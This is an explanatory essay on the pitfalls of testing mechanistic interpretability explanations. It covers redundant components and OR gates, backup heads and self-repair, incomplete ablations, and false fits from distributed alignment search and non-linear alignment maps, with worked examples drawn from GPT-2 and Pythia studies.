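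Defenders of resampling tests can reply that an explanation need only hold on the data it is about. Redwood Research defines a hypothesis as a claim about how a model produces a behaviour on a particular dataset. The four-dimensional version reproduces the model's predictions on familiar patterns, and its failure on new ones doesn't refute a claim limited to the familiar ones. Tests outside the dataset can also mislead. In the discussion of the original causal scrubbing post, one participant warned that an intervention might push the model so far from normal operation that a correct explanation of its ordinary behaviour would fail.

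The reply is sound, but it leaves the researcher with a weaker claim. The four texts in the first example support the claim that Q separates the first two from the last two, but they give no more reason to think it detects questions than to think it detects question marks. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns that an interpretation should reassure someone worried about a model's behavior in new situations only as much as the most malicious implementation that fits it would.

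A researcher can support a broader claim by using the explanation to predict what the model will do on new inputs. Gao and colleagues tested a circuit that determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. They claimed to understand the circuit only on their own task, where they said it estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. If so, unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average, and a very long list should dilute it. As predicted, the extra brackets made the model close a simple list twice, and the long lists made it close nested lists only once. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which were trained without forcing weights to zero.

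## Ablations that leave the relevant computation in place

Even with suitable inputs, ablating a component that matters can leave the model's output unchanged. Another component may carry the same information, later components may compensate for the loss, or the ablation may fail to remove the information it targets. A tester who sees no change may then conclude that the component plays no part, and a hypothesis that omits it passes.

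### When either of two inputs is enough

The simplest case is an OR gate, whose output is on if at least one of its inputs is on. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built one in a tiny model with two attention heads, A1 and A2. Each head outputs 1 when intact and 0 when ablated, and the model applies a function to their total, x. The function ReLU(x) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives an OR gate. ReLU(x − 1) gives an AND gate, which needs both inputs. In a third version, which simply adds its inputs, A2 outputs 1.5 instead of 1:

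| State of the heads | OR gate | AND gate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A1 ablated | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A2 ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experiment compares two rows of this table:

| Experiment | Change in OR gate | Change in AND gate | Change in sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A1 in an intact run | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Ablate both heads in an intact run | −1 | −1 | −2.5 |
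| Restore A1 in a run with both ablated | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Ablating either input to the OR gate leaves the output unchanged, so a tester who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. Yet restoring either input to a corrupted run fully restores the output. With the AND gate, ablating one input destroys the output, and restoring only one has no effect. With the sum, both ablating and restoring a single input change the output.

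Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe ablation as testing whether a component is necessary and restoration as testing whether it is sufficient. Either input to the OR gate is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary, whereas the AND gate needs both.

A circuit that contains A1 but not A2 has a perfect faithfulness score on the OR gate, since ablating A2 alone doesn't change the output. Algorithms that search for small circuits therefore tend to drop one of the two. If an algorithm removes A1 first, the output doesn't change, so it discards A1. It then has to keep A2, because the output now depends on it. If it starts with A2, it keeps A1 instead. An algorithm that estimates the effect of each ablation with everything else intact discards both.

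This makes the result partly arbitrary. Chen and colleagues ran several search algorithms on GPT-2 small, each with 30 random seeds, and counted the connections on which the resulting circuits differed. On the IOI task, one algorithm's 5,000-connection circuits differed from each other on about 510 more connections when it used ablation alone than when it combined ablation with restoration.

### Averages, OR gates and backups

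Whether resampling reveals a second copy of the same information depends on how the model combines the two copies. Suppose A1 and A2 both carry a bit s, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct output is s. A hypothesis includes A1 but not A2, so the tester replaces A2's value with s′, its value on a random input. The intact model makes no errors, and shuffling the labels gives a mean squared error of 0.5.

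| How the model combines A1 and A2 | Output after resampling A2 | Mean squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| It averages them | (s + s′) / 2 | 0.125 | 75% |
| It uses an OR gate | 1 if s or s′ is 1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| It uses A2 only if A1 gives no answer | s | 0 | 100% |

If the model averages the copies, the output is off by a half whenever s and s′ differ, so the test shows that A2 matters. The OR gate fails the test when s is 0 and s′ is 1. It escaped detection in the first example only because both heads were on in the intact run and ablation could only turn them off. A tester would miss the gate's second input in the same way if every input in the dataset had the signal and every replacement lacked it.

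In the last row, A2 is a true backup. A1 always gives an answer on the dataset, so the model never uses A2, and replacing A2 cannot affect the output. The hypothesis therefore passes on every input, not just on average. If the hypothesis instead kept A2 and left out A1, resampling would make A1 give a wrong answer half the time. The model would use that answer, and the hypothesis would fail.

### Backup name movers and the completeness test

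Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that do not normally supply the name in the IOI task but begin to do so when a tester ablates the regular name movers. A tester who ablates one of these backup heads in an otherwise intact model would see little reason to include it in the circuit.

To look for such omissions, Wang and colleagues proposed a completeness test. The tester removes the same components, K, from the circuit C and from the full model G, and compares what is left:

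Incompleteness for K = D(C without K, G without K)

D measures the difference between the outputs of the circuit C and the full model after K is removed from both. A complete circuit should have a low D for every K inside it. When K is empty, this is an ordinary test of faithfulness. If C contains only A1 from the OR gate, both outputs are 1 when K is empty. But when K is A1, the circuit outputs 0 while the model still outputs 1, because it has A2.

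The circuit Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads, so there are about 67 million possible choices of K, too many to try them all. The circuit failed the most demanding versions of the test.

Chen and colleagues instead use a test from later work that needs less computation. It removes the whole circuit from the model and measures how much performance falls. If the circuit contains only one input to an OR gate, the other input keeps the model working, which reveals the omission. However, the test doesn't detect a missing input to an AND gate, because removing the other input is enough to destroy the output, so the circuit looks complete. The faithfulness score would reveal this second kind of omission, since the circuit can't produce the output on its own, so a researcher needs both tests.

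Chen and colleagues combined ablation with restoration in their own search. They classified a connection as part of an AND gate if only ablation found it, part of an OR gate if only restoration found it, and part of a sum if both did. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing circuits found by the combined search hurt the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by ablation alone. Overall, faithfulness did not improve significantly, which they acknowledge makes it hard to show that the new circuits are better. But by their own argument, a complete OR gate is no more faithful than half of one, so faithfulness does not measure the benefit of finding the whole gate.

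In the IOI circuit, the connections into each OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND gates tended to join heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates provide spare routes. But the classification is approximate. If one search keeps more connections than the other, the method mislabels parts of sums as parts of gates, so Chen and colleagues had both searches keep the same number. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since used the same combination of ablation and restoration.

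### How much later layers repair

Backups also occur on another task and in a larger model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and resampled one layer's output at a time.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation should also deprive later layers of useful information.

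When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Some of the later MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, had been lowering the answer's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two responses offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

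McGrath and colleagues used resampling, and later layers still compensated, which weakens Redwood Research's argument that resampling, unlike zero ablation, avoids triggering a fallback. An activation from an unrelated prompt is one the model normally produces, but it does little to promote the answer to the current prompt, and later layers may respond to that. Redwood's hypothetical example also involved a model trained with dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the reason for backup heads. McGrath and colleagues' model, Chinchilla 7B, was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for later layers to compensate.

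Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads in several families of models, using general text instead of one narrow task. They define self-repair as:

Self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit and resampling the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens (words or word fragments) where its direct effect was largest. Later layers partly repaired the loss of many heads, by amounts that varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the original effect, so the ablation improved the prediction. For a few heads with large direct effects, the change in the logit had no clear relationship to the size of the effect, which suggests that the repair was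 sometimes nearly complete.

Part of this repair comes from layer normalisation rather than from backup. Before computing its logits, a model divides its accumulated activations by a measure of their overall size. Ablating a head usually makes that size smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining activations have a larger effect on the logits. If the remaining gap between two logits is 10 and the divisor shrinks by 2%, the gap grows by about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a meaningful average.

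Another part of the repair comes from components that normally work against the ablated head, as the negative name movers do. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. For one head in the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

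Repair is usually partial, so ablating an important component still tends to have a measurable effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that 30% of a component's effect remains when 70% of its loss is repaired. According to Rushing and Nanda, a few components matter far more than the rest, so underestimating an effect often won't change which components a researcher selects. The risk of missing a component is greatest near the cut-off for selection. A head with a direct effect of 1 and 70% repair would show an effect of 0.3, making it appear less important than an unrepaired head with an effect of 0.4.

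### Effects that cancel before the output

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show that a total effect of zero can have two opposite explanations. One component normally passes on its input, u, and a second component adds a term to it. In one version, the second component always subtracts whatever the first produced, so the output is 0. In the other, the second component adds nothing while the first works and supplies u if the first fails, so the output is u. Setting the first component to 0 changes neither output, even though it supplied the whole output in the second version before it was ablated.

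Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares the cancelling case to a falling boulder that makes a hiker duck. Ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have lived if no boulder had fallen. Similarly, a component can influence an important later step even if ablating it leaves the output unchanged.

A researcher who selects components only by their effect on the output will therefore miss some of the steps that build intermediate results. Mueller found an example in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. The circuit included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that led into that feature. When Mueller measured effects on the feature's own activation instead of on the output, a chain of earlier features appeared. Some detected individual numbers, later ones sequences of numbers, and still later ones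 increasing sequences.

### Information that survives the ablation

An ablation can also fail because it leaves some of the targeted information in the activation itself. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so mean ablation with an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which helps the model solve the task. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names.

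The problem is harder to avoid when a tester wants to change only one property of an activation. In causal probing, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a model's activations. The researcher then alters the activations to change that property and observes the model's behaviour. *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) assesses such interventions on two criteria. Completeness is how thoroughly the intervention transforms the representation of the target property, and selectivity is how little it affects other properties. Completeness in this sense describes a single intervention, not whether a circuit includes every component the model uses.

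Suppose a probe assigns a 95% probability to a noun being plural. A counterfactual intervention is meant to make the noun singular, so it should bring this probability close to 0. A nullifying intervention is meant to erase the information about number, so it should bring the probability to 50%. If the nullifying intervention only lowers it to 80%, the model may still produce a plural verb, and a researcher who assumed that the information was gone would wrongly conclude that the model does not use it.

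Canby and colleagues found that nullifying interventions were far less complete than counterfactual ones. They also found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and no leading method consistently achieved both. A later version of the work, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), compares a nullifying and a counterfactual intervention that use almost the same procedure but differ greatly in reliability, which suggests that the goal of erasing a property is part of the problem. The interventions that scored best on both completeness and selectivity also had the most consistent effects on the model's behaviour.

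*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same two criteria and reports perfect completeness for its own method on Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M. It measures selectivity as:

Selectivity = 1 − (shift in the probe's reading of another property) / (largest possible shift)

If a probe's probabilities for another property change from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, the shift is 0.2. The largest possible shift is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78. The combined reliability score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. If completeness were perfect, the score would be about 0.88. But even a perfect completeness score depends on the probe, because the model may be able to use information that the probe cannot detect.

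Replacing a whole activation with one from another input avoids much of this difficulty, because only what the two inputs have in common remains of the original. Incomplete removal is a greater concern for interchange interventions that replace only certain directions within an activation. If the alignment map misses a direction that also carries the variable, later layers can still use the old value.

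### Whether an unused backup belongs in the explanation

It is unclear whether an explanation should include a backup that never acts on the dataset. Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In overdetermination, both rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have broken the bottle. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise.

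With overdetermination, both components act in the ordinary run, so an explanation of what the model does should mention both. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in large language models. Mueller also noted that the effects of similar components usually add up, which makes each component detectable. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues later reported in GPT-2 small are possible examples of overdetermination.

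Backup heads are a case of preemption, and there is a reasonable argument for leaving them out of an explanation. A hypothesis that only has to explain behaviour on a particular dataset need not mention backups that do nothing there. They become active only after an ablation, which may create a combination of activations that no real input could produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair, such as that caused by layer normalisation, may be an uninteresting result of pushing the model into such states. An explanation that covered every response to every ablation would describe how the model reacts to damage as well as how it normally works.

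The argument for including backups is that they affect what the model can do. Removing only the regular name movers wouldn't stop GPT-2 small from solving the IOI task if the backups took over. Mueller also rejects the reply that missing a few components is acceptable, because models may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others. A method that misses redundant components could therefore give a systematically distorted picture. Rushing and Nanda report that on more varied text, backup name movers sometimes copy names even without any ablation.

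Mueller advises ablating the components already found and checking which others then begin to matter. He expects a tester to find the regular component first by ablating it alone, but this works only if the backup restores just part of the output. If the backup restored the output completely, ablating either component alone would not change the output, and the tester would have to ablate both or restore one in a corrupted run.

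McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that normally produces it or with the components that would compensate for its loss. They suggest that theories of actual causality, which concern the causes of particular events, may help. For the IOI task, the answer seems to depend on the claim. It can be true that certain heads supply the name on ordinary IOI sentences but false that GPT-2 small needs those heads to supply it, if backup heads can do so instead. The completeness test measures what happens when parts are missing, so it bears on the second kind of claim, and Wang and colleagues therefore included the backup heads in their circuit.

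## Explanations found by searching for a fit

A researcher who doesn't know where a network stores a variable can let a computer search for the location with the best test score. The score then depends partly on the network and partly on how many possibilities the search could try. If each wrong location has a 1% chance of passing by luck and a researcher tries 100 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Current methods instead adjust hundreds or thousands of numbers to raise the score, so they can find fits that a researcher would almost never find by chance.

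### Distributed alignment search

Networks often spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds V + W and another holds V − W. Replacing either neuron's value with its value from another input can change both variables. But raising both neurons by the same amount changes V and leaves W alone, so V corresponds to a direction in the space of the two neurons' values rather than to a single neuron.

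Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions (*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, 2023). The tester chooses an interpretation, a layer of the network and the number of dimensions for each variable. An orthogonal matrix converts the layer's activations into new coordinates by rotating or reflecting them without stretching them. The tester assigns some of these coordinates to each variable and leaves the rest unassigned.

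To make an interchange intervention, the tester copies a variable's coordinates from the source run into the base run, converts the result back into ordinary activations and lets the network finish its calculation. Gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, then adjusts the matrix (but not the network) to bring the network's answers closer to the interpretation's. After repeating this for many pairs of runs, the tester measures IIA on pairs not used in the search.

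If a variable occupies a single direction v, of length 1, the swap is:

New activation = b + (v · s − v · b) v

Here b and s are the activations in the base and source runs, and v · b measures how far b extends along v. In the two-neuron example, suppose V is 0 and W is 1 in the base run, so b is (1, −1). In the source run V is 1 and W is 0, so s is (1, 1). With v = (1, 1)/√2, the new activation is (2, 0). This would be the neurons' activation if V and W were both 1, so the swap has changed V and kept W.

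DAS searches only linear maps, so it relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks store variables along straight directions. The original method also requires the tester to set the number of dimensions in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version called Boundless DAS that learns this number, which saves a manual search but gives the optimiser one more thing to adjust.

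The first experiments with DAS found perfect alignments for two variables: whether two things are equal, and whether one word implies another, as "puppy" implies "dog". Closer analysis showed that the representation of the second variable could be split into parts that identified the individual words, although the representation of equality could not be split this way. The perfect alignment therefore did not show whether the network stored a relation or the two words from which it follows.

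### A direction made of two unrelated parts

DAS can also find a direction that the network does not use at all on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that receives a number x and outputs the same number. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

Output = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit carries x to the output. The first unit also tracks x, but nothing downstream uses its value, so it is causally disconnected. The second unit is dormant. It would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every input.

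Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. In the plane of the first two units, the base activation is (1, 0) and the source activation is (5, 0). The tester swaps along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along v, so the swap adds (4/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2) to the base activation, which becomes (3, 2). The change in the first unit has no effect, but the dormant unit is now 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input.

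| What the tester copies from the source | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both h₁ and h₂, completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal direction between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Copying both units does nothing, because h₂ is also 0 in the source run. Copying only their diagonal works because it turns a difference in h₁ into a change in h₂. This happens for every pair of inputs, so the diagonal has a perfect IIA as the location of x. A tester who looked only at the score could not tell the diagonal from h₃.

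Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and expect it to be common in the MLP layers of language models. A transformer's layers add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, so one component can send information to a much later one without using the layers in between. An MLP layer in between still receives the information, and its many hidden neurons will usually contain a direction that varies with it but has no effect on the layer's output. Another direction in the same layer can usually produce the signal that the later component uses, so an optimiser can produce the illusion by combining the two directions.

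### The evidence from GPT-2

To test this, Makelov and colleagues returned to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the name movers in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden neurons and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden layer have no effect on later layers.

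The team used DAS to find one direction for the name's position in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They then copied the value along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, to try to make the model choose the wrong name. They measured how often the model's answer switched and how much of the logit gap between the two names disappeared, where more than 100% means that the average preference reversed. The test sentences had different names, objects, places and wording from the ones used in the search.

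| What the tester copies | Reduction in the logit gap | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
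| Only the remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP results resemble those of the small network. The direction learned in the MLP closes almost half the gap, but it loses most of that effect without its disconnected part, and copying the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. The direction learned in the residual stream, however, keeps nearly all its effect when reduced to the part that the name movers can read. It is also close to the direction that most strongly shifts their attention from one name to the other, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions and 1 for identical ones. DAS can therefore find directions that the model uses.

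Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction in its activations that had an even stronger effect on the model's behaviour. This seems to be their most persuasive result, because random weights contain nothing the model learned about names. The direction's effect therefore can't be evidence that training gave this MLP a role in the task.

The team saw the same pattern when they looked for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. They found single directions in MLP layers that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and copying the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They also showed that a swap along one direction is closely related to ROME, which edits facts by making a small change to an MLP's weights. This may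 explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, responded within months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that these directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They see the directions as part of how a network spreads information over its activations, and think an interpretability method should be able to discover them.

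They first argue that the test for illusions also rejects h₃, the good direction in the small network. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so the connected part of any direction must point along (0, 2, 1). For h₃, the connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this vector in the swap formula changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify h₃ as an illusion.

This calculation leaves the connected part at its reduced length of about 0.45, although the swap formula requires a direction of length 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. After rescaling, the swap adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden units, and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so h₃ passes. The diagonal direction has the same connected part after rescaling, so it passes too. The test therefore can't separate the good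 direction from the bad one in this network, which supports the reply's conclusion for a different reason. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs instead of one, so two directions can have different connected parts, and the test can distinguish them.

Wu and colleagues also dispute how much the GPT-2 experiment found. The direction in the MLP switched only 4.2% of answers, in a model that solves the task over 90% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure, and contrast it with the IIA of around 85% in their own work on Alpaca, a larger language model. They add that a large percentage reduction in the logit gap can be trivial. If the model gives one name a probability of 50.5% and the swap lowers this to 50.25%, the gap has halved but the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

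That objection is weaker for the IOI task. The average gap there is about 3.5, so the correct name is roughly 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Closing 46.7% of that gap lowers the ratio to about 6.5, a substantial change even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to a signal, so three components with effects of this size could reverse the answer. Still, a tester who required a high IIA would have rejected the MLP direction, so this example is better evidence of a weakness in the gap measure than of a false acceptance under IIA.

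The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. According to Wu and colleagues, such a direction fits an uninteresting interpretation, in which the answer always comes from the source prompt, and would probably not work for other facts. They recommend training DAS on many examples and testing it on separate ones.

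The two teams agree about where GPT-2 stores the name's position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The teams still disagree about how to describe a direction like the diagonal. One description is that it plays no part in the calculation. Another is that the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel, and the swap separates them. Wu and colleagues compare the small network to the calculation x − x + x, which copies x in two ways.

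Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that rotating the axes of the small network would make the diagonal look like the good direction. They call the diagonal illusory because they treat an MLP layer as a natural unit, separate from the residual stream. They think this is reasonable because attention heads and MLPs tend to do different jobs, and because they would be surprised if every MLP between two communicating components contained a pair of exactly cancelling signals. Their view seems more plausible for claims about what the network does on ordinary inputs, but the swap is enough evidence if the claim is only that a researcher can control the output through the diagonal.

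### When the alignment map can be any function

DAS searches only straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, an alignment exists between almost any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. The alignment map must still be reversible, so that each activation corresponds to one set of coordinates, which the tester can convert back into the activation.

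The proof uses five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable, as texts are | Ordinary runs use only a tiny part of the space of activations |
| Different inputs give different activations in every layer | Each activation identifies its input |
| In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer | The map can always produce the answer it needs |
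| The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in order, with a spare neuron in each layer | Every step has its own coordinate, and the spare one keeps the other information |
| The network solves the task | The network and the algorithm agree before any swap |

Suppose, for example, that a network receives two bits and outputs "true" only if both are 1. If we number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4, the map gives their activations the coordinates (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), so either coordinate alone identifies the whole input. The researcher claims that the first coordinate stores the variable V.

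Now take 01 as the base and 10 as the source. Copying the first coordinate gives (3, 2). No ordinary input produces this pair, so the map is free to convert it into any unused activation. The researcher simply picks one that makes the network give the answer the interpretation requires:

| Interpretation | Value of V from the source, 10 | Required answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| V is the first bit, and the output is "true" if V and the second bit are both 1 | 1 | True |
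| V is whether the bits match, and the output is "true" if they match and the second bit is 1 | They don't match | False |

For the first interpretation, the alignment map converts (3, 2) into an activation that leads to "true", and for the second, into one that leads to "false". The researcher can fill in every other mixed pair in the same way, which makes the map a lookup table for the results of the swaps. Both interpretations therefore reach an IIA of 100% on the same network.

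The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, a single coordinate can identify any activation, and there are always unused activations. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they satisfy these conditions only approximately. Sutter and colleagues also acknowledge that some networks lose information about their inputs or cannot produce every output. They prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random initial weights almost surely keep different inputs distinct.

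The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Building a map this way requires complete knowledge of the network and is extreme overfitting.

### Untrained language models with perfect scores

To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues replaced the orthogonal matrix in DAS with a reversible neural network and used it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In their interpretation of the IOI task, one variable records whether the first or second name is repeated, and the output is the other name.

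With this more flexible map, randomly initialised models of every size reached an IIA of 100%, even though they could not do the task. The theorem does not cover these models because it assumes a network that solves the task. A random network still carries a lot of information about its input, and the map can learn the task itself by using that information to set the activations so that the network outputs the right name.

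The two smallest models cannot do the task even after full training, yet the interpretation could still be aligned to them, though less accurately than before training. The largest model became able to do the task at around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA from the beginning. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance and approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

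The team also tested a small network on whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that this layer no longer represented the relevant variables in a simple form. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Even an untrained version of this network reached more than 80%.

Flexible maps did not always produce a high IIA. For the interpretation that the network stores an exact copy of its first input, IIA stayed near 50% with every map. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the map was too small to use it. Whether the score is low or high can therefore depend on how powerful the search is.

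### Whether limits on the search solve the problem

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. The construction in the proof then fails, because a rotation cannot convert each mixed pair of coordinates into whatever activation the researcher chooses. A linear map is also reasonable if there is independent evidence that the network stores the variable along a direction. But researchers have found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and a method restricted to single directions may miss such structures or describe them badly.

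The restriction to linear maps also doesn't rule out every false fit. The diagonal in the small network is a false fit even though it is linear and one-dimensional, the most restricted case that DAS allows. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of a task. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in places through which all the relevant information must pass, especially the residual stream, and then checking which components write to the direction and which read from it. This addresses the illusion they describe more directly than requiring linearity does.

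A second remedy is to require that the map work on new inputs. In the main IOI experiment, the map succeeded on new sentences, but these used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, IIA on the test set was low. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names instead of finding a general variable.

However, the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLP kept its effect on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns. Testing on new inputs exposes a map that has memorised its training examples, but a disconnected direction can track a feature just as reliably on new inputs as on old ones. A failure on new data doesn't always mean the original alignment was wrong, because a network might store a variable differently for different kinds of input.

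The third remedy is to penalise complicated maps. Researchers have already debated this for probes, because a powerful probe may learn to compute a property that the network never uses. They have proposed measuring how well the probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the information needed to describe both the probe and its errors, but none of these proposals settled the debate.

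The data do not determine how to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Suppose a linear map has an IIA of 90%, a one-layer map has 97% and an eight-layer map has 100%. A strong penalty on complexity selects the linear map, and a weak penalty selects the eight-layer map. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. They felt that the linear map's close match with the training of the largest Pythia model favoured a linear explanation, but could not formalise this intuition.

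A penalty can still be useful for comparisons. If a simple map works on a trained model but only a complex one works on an untrained copy, training has evidently made the variable easier to reach. This claim about the model is weaker than the claim that it uses the variable, but a single high score from a flexible map doesn't support even the weaker claim.

### Several explanations of one network

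Limiting the map would not guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the usual tests leave only one explanation when the behaviour and the rules for judging explanations are fixed. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely, and the paper applies this idea to explanations.

They trained networks small enough to examine every candidate explanation of the kinds they considered. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. They first listed the network's circuits, kept those that reproduced all its answers, and looked for logic gates that could describe the neurons in each. Then they started from candidate algorithms and searched the network for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an IIA of 100%.

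Both approaches produced more than one answer at every stage. Several circuits had no errors, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. The network was perfectly aligned with more than one algorithm, and a single algorithm matched several groups of neurons. Because the team searched exhaustively, these results don't come from sampling error or from an optimiser that stopped too early.

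It is easy to see how one neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron in an XOR network holds the sum of the two inputs. An interpretation may divide its activations into "true" and "false" at different points:

| Inputs | Activation | "True" above 0.5 | "True" above 1.5 | "True" between 0.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | False | False | False |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | True | False | True |
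| 11 | 2 | True | True | False |
| Gate | | OR | AND | XOR |

All three columns correctly describe the relationship between the inputs and the activation. They conflict only if each is taken as a complete description of what the neuron stores. The neuron distinguishes inputs with at least one 1 from inputs with none, and it also distinguishes 11 from everything else. But the claim that it stores only whether at least one input is 1 contradicts the claim that it stores only whether both are, and both claims are false because the activation has three values.

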